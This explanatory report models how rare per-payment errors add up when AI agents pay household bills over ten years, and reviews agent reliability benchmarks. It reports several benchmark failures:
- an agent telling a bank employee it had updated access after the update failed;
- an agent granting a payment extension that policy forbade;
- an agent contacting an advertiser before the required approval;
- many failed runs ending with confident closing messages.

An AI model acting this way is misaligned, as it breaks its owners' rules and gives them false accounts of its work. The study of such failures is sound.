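# How small error rates add up when AI agents make payments for years

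## How rare errors add up over ten years of payments

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by taking steps in other systems, such as an inbox, a web shop or a bank account. It can pay bills, buy goods and move money between accounts without a person watching. Someone who hands over their payments to an agent needs it to get several hundred payments right every year, for many years.

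To pay an electricity bill, for example, the agent opens the supplier's email, reads the amount, reads the due date and reads the supplier's account number. It compares the amount with last month's, checks past transfers to make sure the bill is still unpaid, and checks the bank balance. Then it picks the account to pay from, submits the transfer and files the confirmation. Each of these ten steps is an action, and together they make one payment, meaning one completed instruction to move money.

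A payment is wrong if the agent sends it to the wrong payee, in the wrong amount or on the wrong date, or if the agent sends it twice or forgets to send it. The per-payment error rate is the share of payments that go wrong, and the per-action error rate is the share of single actions that go wrong. Payments count as right or wrong according to the bank's ledger, whatever the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, makes the same distinction for a flight booking. The agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

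### The rule

Suppose that an agent gets each payment wrong with probability q, and that the result of one payment has no bearing on the next. It then gets one payment right with probability 1 − q, two in a row with probability (1 − q) × (1 − q), and N in a row with probability

(1 − q)^N

Reliability engineers have long used the same product, (1 − q)^N, for machines in which every part has to work. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a short proof that this product never exceeds e^(−qN), where e is about 2.718. The logarithm's curve lies below its tangent line, so the logarithm of 1 − q is never larger than −q. Multiplying by N and undoing the logarithm gives the bound. When q is small, the two expressions are nearly equal, so the chance of a run without errors can be estimated from Nq alone. If Nq equals 1, that chance is about 37%, whether for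 a hundred payments with a 1% error rate or ten thousand with a 0.01% error rate.

Nq is also the expected number of errors, because each payment contributes q errors on average and these averages add. This is true even when the errors depend on one another, so calculating the expected number requires fewer assumptions than calculating the chance of having no errors.

*Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, said a 1% error rate over a plan of 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", until it is random whether the answer is right. The formula gives much worse odds than that, since 0.99 to the power of 5,000 is less than one in a billion billion. But his 5,000 steps belong to a single plan, in which an early error can spoil everything after it. Errors compound in the same way across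 the ten actions behind an electricity bill. Across separate payments they mostly just add up, because a wrong transfer to the electricity company in March does not affect the rent in April.

### A decade of payments

A good source for N is a yearly diary study by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in which people record every payment they make. *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (O'Brien and Phelps, 2026) reports that the average US consumer made 47 payments a month in 2025. At that rate, a consumer makes 564 payments a year and 5,640 in a decade. The count includes groceries, bills, taxes and money sent to friends. It also includes both credit card purchases and payments of the card bill, which suits this estimate because an agent could get either one wrong.

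The ten-year total of 5,640 payments is approximate. The 6,079 participants each kept the diary for three days in October, so an annual total treats October as a typical month. The monthly average also changes from year to year. It fell from 45.9 in 2016 to 34.8 in 2020, then rose to 48.2 in 2024 (Foster, Greene and Stavins, 2025, *2024 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*). Applying each October's average from 2016 to 2025 to its whole year gives about 5,030 payments, roughly a tenth fewer than 5,640. Income makes a larger difference. Consumers in households with less than $25,000 a year averaged 31 payments a month and those in households with $150,000 or more averaged 58, a range of 3,720 to 6,960 over a decade. These figures are per consumer, so the total for a household roughly doubles if it has two adults instead of one. All these differences are within a factor of about two,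 while the error rates at issue differ by factors of ten.

People make most of these payments in person. O'Brien and Phelps put 30 of the 47 monthly payments in shops, restaurants, petrol stations and similar places, where an agent that works through an inbox and a bank account can do little. The other 17 are remote (online, by phone or by post). That comes to 204 a year, so a fairer guess at what one person could hand over to an agent today is 200 payments a year, or 2,000 in a decade. Bills make up about half of these, since Foster and colleagues count ten bill payments a month in 2024, more than 85% of them remote.

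At four levels of reliability, the sums come out as follows.

| Share of payments that are right | Expected errors in 5,640 payments | Chance of no error | Expected errors in 2,000 payments | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 56 | practically nil | 20 | practically nil |
| 99.9% | 5.6 | 0.4% | 2 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 0.56 | 57% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.999% | 0.06 | 94.5% | 0.02 | 98% |

The average consumer makes 47 payments a month. An agent that gets 99% of them right makes an error about every nine weeks on average. The first error is likely to come sooner. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of having made no errors drops below one half at step 69, and the average consumer makes 69 payments in about six weeks. At 99.9% accuracy, errors are about 21 months apart on average.

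At 99.99% accuracy, errors are nearly 18 years apart on average, but each user can still expect 0.56 errors in ten years. This means that 57% of users see none in that time, 32% see exactly one and 11% see two or more. Even at 99.999%, the rate in the last row, a company with a million customers each making 564 payments a year would have 5,640 wrong payments to deal with every year.

The cost of an error is harder to estimate. *2025 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (Foster and Hitczenko, 2026) gives an average payment of $141. At that size, the 56 errors of a 99% agent involve about $8,000 over the decade, and the 5.6 errors of a 99.9% agent about $800, out of some $800,000 in total payments. Much of that money would not be lost, since some errors, such as sending the right sum two days early, cost almost nothing. However, an agent's errors would fall disproportionately on bills,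 which are larger than most payments. Bills made up 20% of payments by number in 2024 and 60% by value, which puts the average bill a little above $400.

### The requirement in reverse

A 95% chance of an error-free decade requires (1 − q)^5,640 = 0.95, which gives an error rate q of about 0.0009%. For a 50% chance, the error rate is about 0.012%.

These rates are per payment. If a payment takes ten actions and an error in any of them makes the payment wrong, the probability that the payment is correct is (1 − a)^10, where a is the error rate per action. For small a, the error rate per payment is about ten times a, so the permitted rate per action is about a tenth of the permitted rate per payment.

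| Aim over ten years | Number of payments | Highest error rate per payment | Highest error rate per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of no error | 5,640 | 0.0009% (1 in 110,000) | 0.00009% (1 in 1.1 million) |
| 95% chance of no error | 2,000 | 0.0026% (1 in 39,000) | 0.00026% (1 in 390,000) |
| Even chance of no error | 5,640 | 0.012% (1 in 8,100) | 0.0012% (1 in 81,000) |
| Even chance of no error | 2,000 | 0.035% (1 in 2,900) | 0.0035% (1 in 29,000) |

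The number of payments matters less than the degree of assurance. Cutting the workload from 5,640 payments to 2,000 relaxes the requirement by a factor of 2.8, compared with a factor of 13 for lowering the assurance from 95% to 50%.

Someone who could accept one wrong payment in ten years, and wants a 95% chance of no more than that, needs an error rate of about 0.006% over 5,640 payments, or one in 16,000. That is about seven times the rate they could allow if they wanted the same chance of no wrong payments at all. Whether accepting one error is sensible depends on which payment goes wrong, because sending a house deposit to a stranger's account is far more serious than paying twice for a magazine subscription.

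The per-action column uses the strictest standard, counting a payment as wrong if any action in it is wrong. An agent that gets 99% of its actions right would then get only 90.4% of its payments right and make 539 errors in the decade, about one a week. In practice, some mistakes do not affect the payment, and others can be caught in time. If the agent misfiles the confirmation, the electricity company still has its money, and an agent that misreads $84 as $840 may notice when it looks at last month's bill. Other mistakes, such as a wrong digit in the account number, will go uncaught unless somebody designs a later step to check for them.

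### How tests score repeated success

Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct results. The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so developers often run each task several times. The two common ways of scoring these runs have confusingly similar names.

The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability θ, pass@k is 1 − (1 − θ)^k, which rises towards 100% as k grows. The score pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, gives this as θ^k for independent attempts, which falls towards zero as k grows. For an agent that succeeds three times in four, Anthropic calculates a pass^3 of about 42%, while the agent's pass@3 is 98%.

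*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because pass@k came into use for work like programming, where someone can ask for ten versions of a function, test them all and keep the one that works. An airline's customer has only one conversation with the agent. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) criticizes pass@k with the example of a twenty-sided die that succeeds on only one face. Its pass@100 is 99.4%, although it fails on 95% of rolls. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) suggests reading the two scores together, because a pass^k far below the pass@k is a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

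Pass@k is close to useless for payments because the first attempt may already have sent the money by the time a second begins, and the retry would then send it again. Pass^k is the household's formula with k in place of N, so the chance of an error-free decade is in effect pass^5,640.

Raising a benchmark's headline score to the power of 5,640 doesn't give the chance of a decade without errors, for two reasons. A household makes many different payments, whereas pass^k repeats one task, and benchmarks then average the results over tasks of unequal difficulty. If an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds at each of the others half the time, its average on single attempts is 75%. Raising 75% to the eighth power predicts that it passes eight attempts in a row 10% of the time, but its actual pass^8 is about 50%, because it never fails the easy tasks.

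Estimating pass^k also requires at least k runs of each task. Yao and colleagues consider every way to pick k runs from those on record and calculate the share of picks in which every run succeeded. With eight runs and six successes, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%. A tester would have to run every task 5,640 times to estimate pass^k directly for a household's decade of payments.

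### What the sum takes for granted

The rule assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate is constant and that nobody repairs an error. Each assumption is doubtful.

The clearest exception to independence is a persistent error, a mistake that recurs because its cause stays in place. An agent that has stored the wrong account number for the electricity company will misdirect twelve payments a year until someone notices. Errors also cluster in benchmark runs. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on long chains of linked software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when given them one at a time. If its errors were independent, it would be expected to pass 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Some of that gap comes from more lenient grading of the chains.

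Clustering changes which users get errors but not the expected number of errors. Suppose an agent has an average error rate of 0.01%, but half of its users have simple finances and never see an error, while the other half see errors at a rate of 0.02%. The average is still 0.56 errors per user per decade, but the share of users with no errors in that decade rises from 57% to 66%, and the remaining users get more errors each. The expected numbers are therefore more reliable than the estimated chances of an error-free decade, which are usually too low when errors cluster.

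The household formula assumes a constant error rate. Wang and colleagues use a more general rule that gives each step its own hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing at that step given no failure so far, and multiplies together the chances of surviving every step. The hazard would surely change over ten years, because the provider will replace the model several times, mostly for the better, and suppliers will redesign their invoices. A short period of high error rates can cause more errors than years of normal operation. If a faulty update pushes the error rate to 5% for one month, the agent makes about 2.4 errors in that month, about four times as many as an agent with 99.99% accuracy makes in the whole decade.

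The requirement probably looks so hard to meet mainly because it assumes that errors are never repaired. Wang and colleagues illustrate how much repair can matter with a small model in which an agent has three possible states: clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean agent has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated agent also has a 25% chance per step of finding and fixing its error, about 60% survive, even though clean agents pick up errors at the same rate. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

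The residual error rate is therefore a better measure of what customers finally suffer. It is the share of payments that are wrong and that nobody catches in time or corrects afterwards. The term comes from telecommunications. Electropedia's *residual error-rate* (1991), an entry in the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as the number of wrongly received bits or characters that the error-control equipment fails to detect or correct, divided by the total number sent. For payments, if q is the error rate per payment and d is the share of errors caught or repaired, the residual rate is q × (1 − d).

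When the residual rate replaces q, the thresholds apply to the agent and its safety net together. Banks and card companies already reverse many payment errors. An agent that gets one payment in a thousand wrong has an error rate about a hundred times too high for a 95% chance of making 5,640 payments over ten years without an error. To reach that 95% chance, the agent's own checks, the bank and the customer would together have to correct 99.1% of its errors. If the agent got one payment in a hundred wrong, they would have to correct 99.91%.

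## Business tasks repeated twenty times: what pass^k shows

Repeating each task shows whether an agent fails occasionally at every task or every time at a few, which an average success rate cannot show. In τ-bench, the test by Yao and colleagues that introduced pass^k, an agent talks with a simulated customer, follows a company's written policy and changes records in a database. The agent passes only if the database ends up correct. Thinkingbox-Bench, the set of business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, has the same design and gives each agent 20 attempts at every task.

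### How the test works

Researchers at Microsoft and four universities wrote 507 tasks for five fictional companies. Each company has about a hundred tasks, which cover online shopping, hotel bookings, car insurance, staff IT support at a digital bank, or IT and personnel requests at a consulting firm. They modelled the tasks on confidential records of real support cases and invented all the names and data. The agent gets around 30 tools for looking up and changing records, and a policy manual of between 945 and 3,684 words. The average task is slightly shorter than paying the electricity bill, taking four to nine actions depending on the company.

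A second language model plays the customer. It opens with an incomplete request and gives details such as an order number only when the agent asks. When the conversation ends, a program compares the whole database with the one correct end state. A single wrong field, missing update or extra record fails the attempt. In 30 of the tasks, the grader also checks the final message, for instance whether the agent told a guest that the hotel cannot guarantee a room preference. The database then returns to its starting state for the next attempt.

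### The same average with different failures

Eighteen models made 10,140 attempts each. Four of them show the range of behaviour: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi-K3 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Published pass^20 | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
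| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts overall, solving 241 of the 507 tasks all 20 times and 106 of them never. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would pass 20 attempts in a row with probability 0.665^20, or 0.03%. It would then most likely solve no task every time, and almost certainly solve each task at least once. The 106 tasks it never solved account for 62% of its failed attempts. The rest come from the other 160 tasks, where it succeeded about 60% of the time.

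GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but GPT-6 Astra solved more than three times as many tasks on every attempt and failed almost five times as many on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra's pattern is better for payments if somebody can test each kind of payment first and hand over only the kinds that work. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, but that helps little with payments, which can't be retried.

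Even tasks that an agent completed correctly 20 times out of 20 may have error rates too high for a household. An agent that gets a task wrong 1% of the time still has an 82% chance of passing 20 attempts in a row, and at that rate it would make 56 wrong payments in a decade.

### Two ways of estimating pass^k

The published pass^20 figures are slightly too high for most models because of how the researchers calculated them. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the formula for Yao and colleagues' estimate is

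C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is the true value. When k equals n, it gives 1 if every attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. With 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is therefore just the share of tasks that the agent solved all 20 times.

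The plug-in estimator, (c/n)^k, instead treats the observed success rate as the true one. For k = 20, a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts contributes 0.95^20, or 36%, while the unbiased estimator gives it zero. Thinkingbox-Bench uses the plug-in estimator because the unbiased one gives zero whenever there are fewer than k successes, so it cannot separate weak models from one another.

The plug-in estimate, which raises the observed success rate to the twentieth power, is biased upward. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 90%, its true pass^20 is 12%. Twenty attempts will sometimes produce 19 or 20 successes by luck, and these lucky runs raise the average estimate much more than unlucky runs lower it. The estimate for this agent averages 26%, more than double the true value.

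The published results show the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a pass^20 of 11.75%, but it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.68%) every time. The paper gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.62%, while Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports that it solved 25.25% of tasks every time. The corresponding figures are 17.60% and 13.4% for Kimi-K3, and 46.89% and 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

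Claude Opus 5 is an exception. Its published 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507, and it almost certainly comes from the unbiased formula, because a plug-in estimate would be higher unless the model's 160 partly solved tasks added almost nothing. When unbiased figures are used for both models, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by two percentage points, compared with about half a point in the published figures. The unbiased figures are better for judging a payment agent, because an agent that pays a bill correctly 19 times out of 20 still needs supervision.

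### Which tasks fail, and how

Success rates varied widely by type of business. Averaged over 14 models, agents succeeded on 59% of attempts at the retail tasks and 33% at the car insurance tasks, with the other three businesses between 36% and 40%. The researchers suggest that models may be more familiar with the standard procedures of online shops. The ranking of models also varied by business. Claude Opus 5 scored 81% in retail but 50% in hotel bookings, where GPT-5.4 scored 68%. Kimi-K3 had the best retail score, 82%, but scored only 41% at the bank's IT desk. None of the five companies pays household bills. The nearest equivalents are refunds at the retailer and payment extensions at the insurer, and a good average over all five businesses is weak evidence that an agent handles either task well.

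The researchers sorted the failed attempts into four types. On average, the agent failed to recover from a tool error or failed lookup in 80% of them, made a wrong change that went through in 10%, left the customer's request unresolved in 7%, and looked things up but never made the change in 3%. The sorting rules give priority to tool errors, so an attempt with both a tool error and a wrong update counts as a tool error. This makes the 80% an upper estimate of the share of failures that tool errors caused.

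In one tool failure, an employee at the bank had permission to read an internal system and asked for permission to edit it. The agent tried to grant this but got an error because the employee already had access. It should have removed the old permission and issued the new one. Instead, it told the employee that it had updated the access.

Some failures produce no error message. A customer of the insurer asked for more time to pay $210. Company policy allowed her two such arrangements in twelve months, and the agent looked up her history and saw that she had already had two. It granted a third anyway, and every tool call went through. Wrong changes like this made up 30% of the failures in car insurance. They are the most worrying type for payments because a bank will also carry out a valid instruction to pay the wrong amount.

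Most failed attempts looked finished. Among 79,853 failures by 12 models, 81% ended with a normal closing message after the agent had changed at least one record. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error. The database comparison found an extra change in 43% of the failures and found that a required change was missing in 25%. In a household's accounts, these errors would be a duplicate payment and a missed payment.

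Many of these failures would be harmless, however. In one attempt, the agent found a customer's complaint about a lost parcel and correctly told her its status, but failed because it left the complaint open when policy required putting it on hold. The equivalent in bill payment is a misfiled confirmation.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Two language models checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% for an unsupported or contradictory claim. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags. In conversations with Claude Opus 5, the flagged share was 1.7%, far too low to explain a failure rate of 33.5%.

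### Results from newer tests

Later benchmarks use fewer repetitions, usually three, but test newer models. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step changes in software products and gives no partial credit. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), an agent must reach the goal, follow the required process and leave protected data alone. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts agents through 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations, alongside coworkers played by language models.

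The table compares the share of tasks each agent solved every time with the share expected if all tasks were equally hard for it. The Thinkingbox-Bench figures use the unbiased estimator.

| Test | Model | Attempts per task | Success on one attempt | Solved every time, if tasks were equally hard | Solved every time, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 0.03% | 47.5% |
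| Thinkingbox-Bench | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 0.001% | 13.4% |
| *E-Bench* | Kimi-K3 | 3 | 73.8% | 40% | 58.8% |
| *BizAgentBench* | GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 61.3% | 23% | 40.0% |
| Barres and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 68.2% | 32% | 50.0% |

Failures cluster in particular tasks in every row. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model here, solved 84% of the workdays at least once and 50% every time, so it solved 34% on some runs but not others.

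In one of these inconsistent workdays, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast has displaced a show in which an advertiser had booked time. The agent may offer a replacement slot only after the sales manager agrees. It did everything right in one of three runs, but in the other two it wrote to the advertiser before the manager had approved. In one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the run still failed because the advertiser had already received the email. Similarly, when an agent pays the wrong person, that person may already have the money by the time the agent tries to correct the mistake.

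In half of the 32 inconsistent tasks, the agent did something it had to avoid in at least one failed run. Giving models more time to reason cut their failures to act by 30% but their failures to hold back by only 10%. A payment agent often has to hold back, for example when a bill is already paid or the agent's owner is disputing the amount.

Barres and colleagues also asked five models to read 446 finished runs and judge whether the agent had handled the day well, without giving them the list of requirements. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed. An agent with a 0.1% error rate needs 99.1% of its errors corrected for a 95% chance of an error-free decade, so a general review by a second model that caught 38% of wrong payments would clearly not be enough. A check designed for payments should do better, because checking an amount against an invoice is easier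 than judging whether an offer was premature.

### What clustering means for households

Suppose two groups of 1,000 households each have an average error rate of 0.1% per payment. In the first group, every household has that rate. In the second, ten households have an error rate of 10% and the other 990 have no errors. If each household makes 5,640 payments over a decade, both groups can expect 5,640 errors in total, or an average of 5.6 per household.

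In the first group, only 0.4% of households get through the decade without an error. In the second, 99% do, but the other ten households get 564 errors each, roughly one a week. Both agents get 99.9% of payments right on average, so the average error rate doesn't show that the first agent's errors are spread across almost all households while the second's are concentrated in ten.

Clustered errors are easier to notice. A household with a 10% error rate would see four or five wrong payments in the first month and would probably stop using the agent long before reaching 564 errors. A household with a 0.1% rate sees an error about every 21 months and may take each one for a fluke. But clustering also makes problems harder to find before launch. A company that tests the second agent on 100 randomly chosen households has a 37% chance of including none of the unlucky ones and so seeing no errors.

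Errors can also cluster within a household. If the agent always misreads the water company's invoices, it gets twelve payments a year wrong and the other 552 right. This 2.1% error rate is far above any of the limits for an error-free decade, but the owner can fix the problem by paying the water bill personally. This works for an agent that fails like GPT-6 Astra, though it would not help much with Kimi-K3, which failed some of its attempts at 80% of the tasks.

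Requests for the same transaction can differ greatly in difficulty, which helps explain why some tasks and users get more errors than others. *WRIT* (Gu, Han and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of booking a flight from Newark to Houston. If the customer names the departure time, the agent needs two lookups before booking. If the customer wants the fastest flight on either of two days from either of two airports, the agent needs nine lookups to make the same booking. Likewise, an agent has less to get wrong when paying for a household with one bank account and fixed bills than for one with several accounts and instructions to pay from whichever has the most money.

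The evidence that errors cluster by user is much weaker than the evidence that they cluster by task. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company PayPal, gave simulated customers different personalities, such as impatient or easily distracted. On the same task, a support agent's pass rate was 100% with some personalities and 50% with others. But the experiment had only 19 conversations across five tasks and four personalities, about one per combination, so the difference could easily be chance.

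### Why repeated runs diverge

An agent that handles a request correctly once can fail at the same request later, for several reasons. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) separated three of these reasons with experiments on OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks on a desktop computer. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

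Language models normally pick each word partly by chance, but this randomness does not fully explain their inconsistent results. With it switched off, three smaller models still failed on some repetitions of tasks that they had solved. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third.

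Small visual changes can also make an agent less reliable. With purely cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. The differences in score for GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 were too small to rule out chance. Over ten years, a payment agent will encounter many redesigned bank pages and invoices.

Vague instructions were a larger problem. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what would count as success, and the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. They used the grading program to write the clearer versions, so an ordinary user, who may not think of every ambiguity beforehand, should expect a smaller gain.

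This is encouraging for payments. "Pay my credit card" could mean the minimum payment, the latest statement or the whole balance, and an agent may choose differently from month to month. The owner can clarify this once, and the answer will apply to 120 monthly payments over the decade.

The third reason is that an agent may choose a different plan each time, and some plans are more fragile than others. Starting from the clarified tasks, the researchers extracted a plan from earlier runs, gave it to the agent and refined it once. GPT-5 improved further, from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi 2.5 from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse, from 67.3% to 66.2%. The method relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, which a household would have to find out from bank statements and suppliers. If a saved plan contained a mistake, the agent would repeat it every month.

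### Hard tasks and routine bills

Claude Opus 5's score of 66.5% is a poor predictor of how often an agent would get ordinary payments wrong, because the people who build benchmarks look for tasks that agents fail. At that success rate, an agent would get about 16 of the average consumer's 47 monthly payments wrong. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) report that Ofir Press, who created a well-known programming benchmark, considers a new benchmark dead if the best model already scores 80%. El Filali and Bedar recommend aiming for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. A test of ordinary electricity bills would be useless for comparing models if nearly all models scored close to 100%.

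The workdays in Barres and colleagues' test went through this kind of selection. The researchers generated 3,354 candidates, filtered them partly for difficulty and kept 100. At least one of four strong models had failed each of these at least once. Professionals also did some of the workdays, and those working without an AI assistant fully passed 6.2% of them. These participants were new to the simulated company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed, so their score is not a good estimate of how often professionals fail at their real jobs, and the agents' scores call for the same caution.

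Thinkingbox-Bench could include a task even if no model had failed it, but its designers deliberately added missing information, approval rules and exceptions, and they don't claim that the tasks are typical of office work. The same models had very different results on easier tasks, a set of 164 short programming exercises run through the same software. Claude Opus 5 got 95.2% of the exercises right on a single attempt and solved 94.5% five times out of five. Eight models that scored between 19% and 67% on the business tasks all scored between 90% and 96% on the exercises.

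In other respects the benchmark is easier than running a household's finances. The simulated customer is patient, never changes its mind and is told not to invent facts. The records also return to a clean state before each attempt, so errors can't carry over from one attempt to the next. The scores therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on the error rate for routine bills. Measuring that rate would take far more than 20 runs of each bill.

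## The Princeton reliability study and the difficulty of proving that failures are rare

An average score doesn't show which payments an agent will get wrong or how bad the mistakes will be. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures these separately from accuracy. The Princeton researchers took their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a rare failure can kill people. Their first version, from February 2026, found that 18 months of new models had brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. The final version covers 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026 and reaches the same conclusion.

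### Four kinds of reliability

The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The other set is 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, deliberate faults and changed data formats. They group their twelve measures into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

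The main consistency measure compares the five results on each task. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if all the runs end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. Four successes out of five score 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because accuracy is scored separately. The other consistency measures compare which actions the agent took, in what order, and how much time and money it used.

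Four readers noticed a mistake in the February version's formula, which gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected scores, averaged over both sets of tasks, range from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's latest results.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under worse conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. In one test, the software injects faults such as timeouts and server errors into a fifth of the agent's tool calls. In another, field names and formats change, so that 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM. In a third, the instructions are reworded, with typos and abbreviations. Most models handle faults and new formats well, but rewording still lowers the accuracy of several, especially on GAIA.

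Predictability is whether the agent can identify when it is likely to be wrong. To measure safety, a language model checks each run's record for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check or making a change the customer never asked for, and rates how much harm the errors could do. The most common violation in the airline tasks, for all models, was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.5 a compliance score of 0.936, so it broke at least one rule in about 6% of tasks.

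The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

### Accuracy and reliability over time

The table compares older and newer models. The Google figures come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, and the figures for OpenAI's older model come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

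| Models | Tasks | Accuracy | Reliability | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | Airline | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | Airline | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
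| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | Airline | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.81 → 0.89 | 0.73 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.72 |

Accuracy rose by more points than reliability in every row, but reliability started higher and had less room to rise, partly because most models were already close to the maximum for robustness. A fairer comparison is how much each model's shortfall from a perfect score shrank. On the airline tasks, Gemini Flash roughly halved both its failure rate and its shortfall in reliability. On GAIA, its failure rate fell by 61% and its shortfall in reliability by 38%. For the two Pro models on GAIA, the reductions were 50% and 18%.

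Reliability therefore lags much more on open-ended research questions than on structured tasks. Paying a bill through a bank's software is closer to the airline tasks than to open-ended research. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows a similar contrast, with a consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. The tracker does not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and its newest model dates from May 2026.

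### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred tasks and gets 80 right. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures. The score is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

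An agent's confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating its wrong payments from its correct ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments and gets ten wrong. If it reports 99% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but its owner can't tell which ten to check. Checking 50 payments at random would find half an error on average. Another agent with ten errors might report 60% confidence on every correct payment and 40% on every wrong one. Its calibration would be poor, but its owner could find all ten errors by checking the ten payments with the lowest confidence.

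Gemini Flash resembles the first agent. On the airline tasks, the older version scored 59% for accuracy and 0.60 for calibration, and the newer one scored 81% and 0.81. An agent that reported near-total confidence every time would get similar figures, and its calibration would improve only because it succeeded more often. Gemini Flash's discrimination on these tasks stayed close to guessing.

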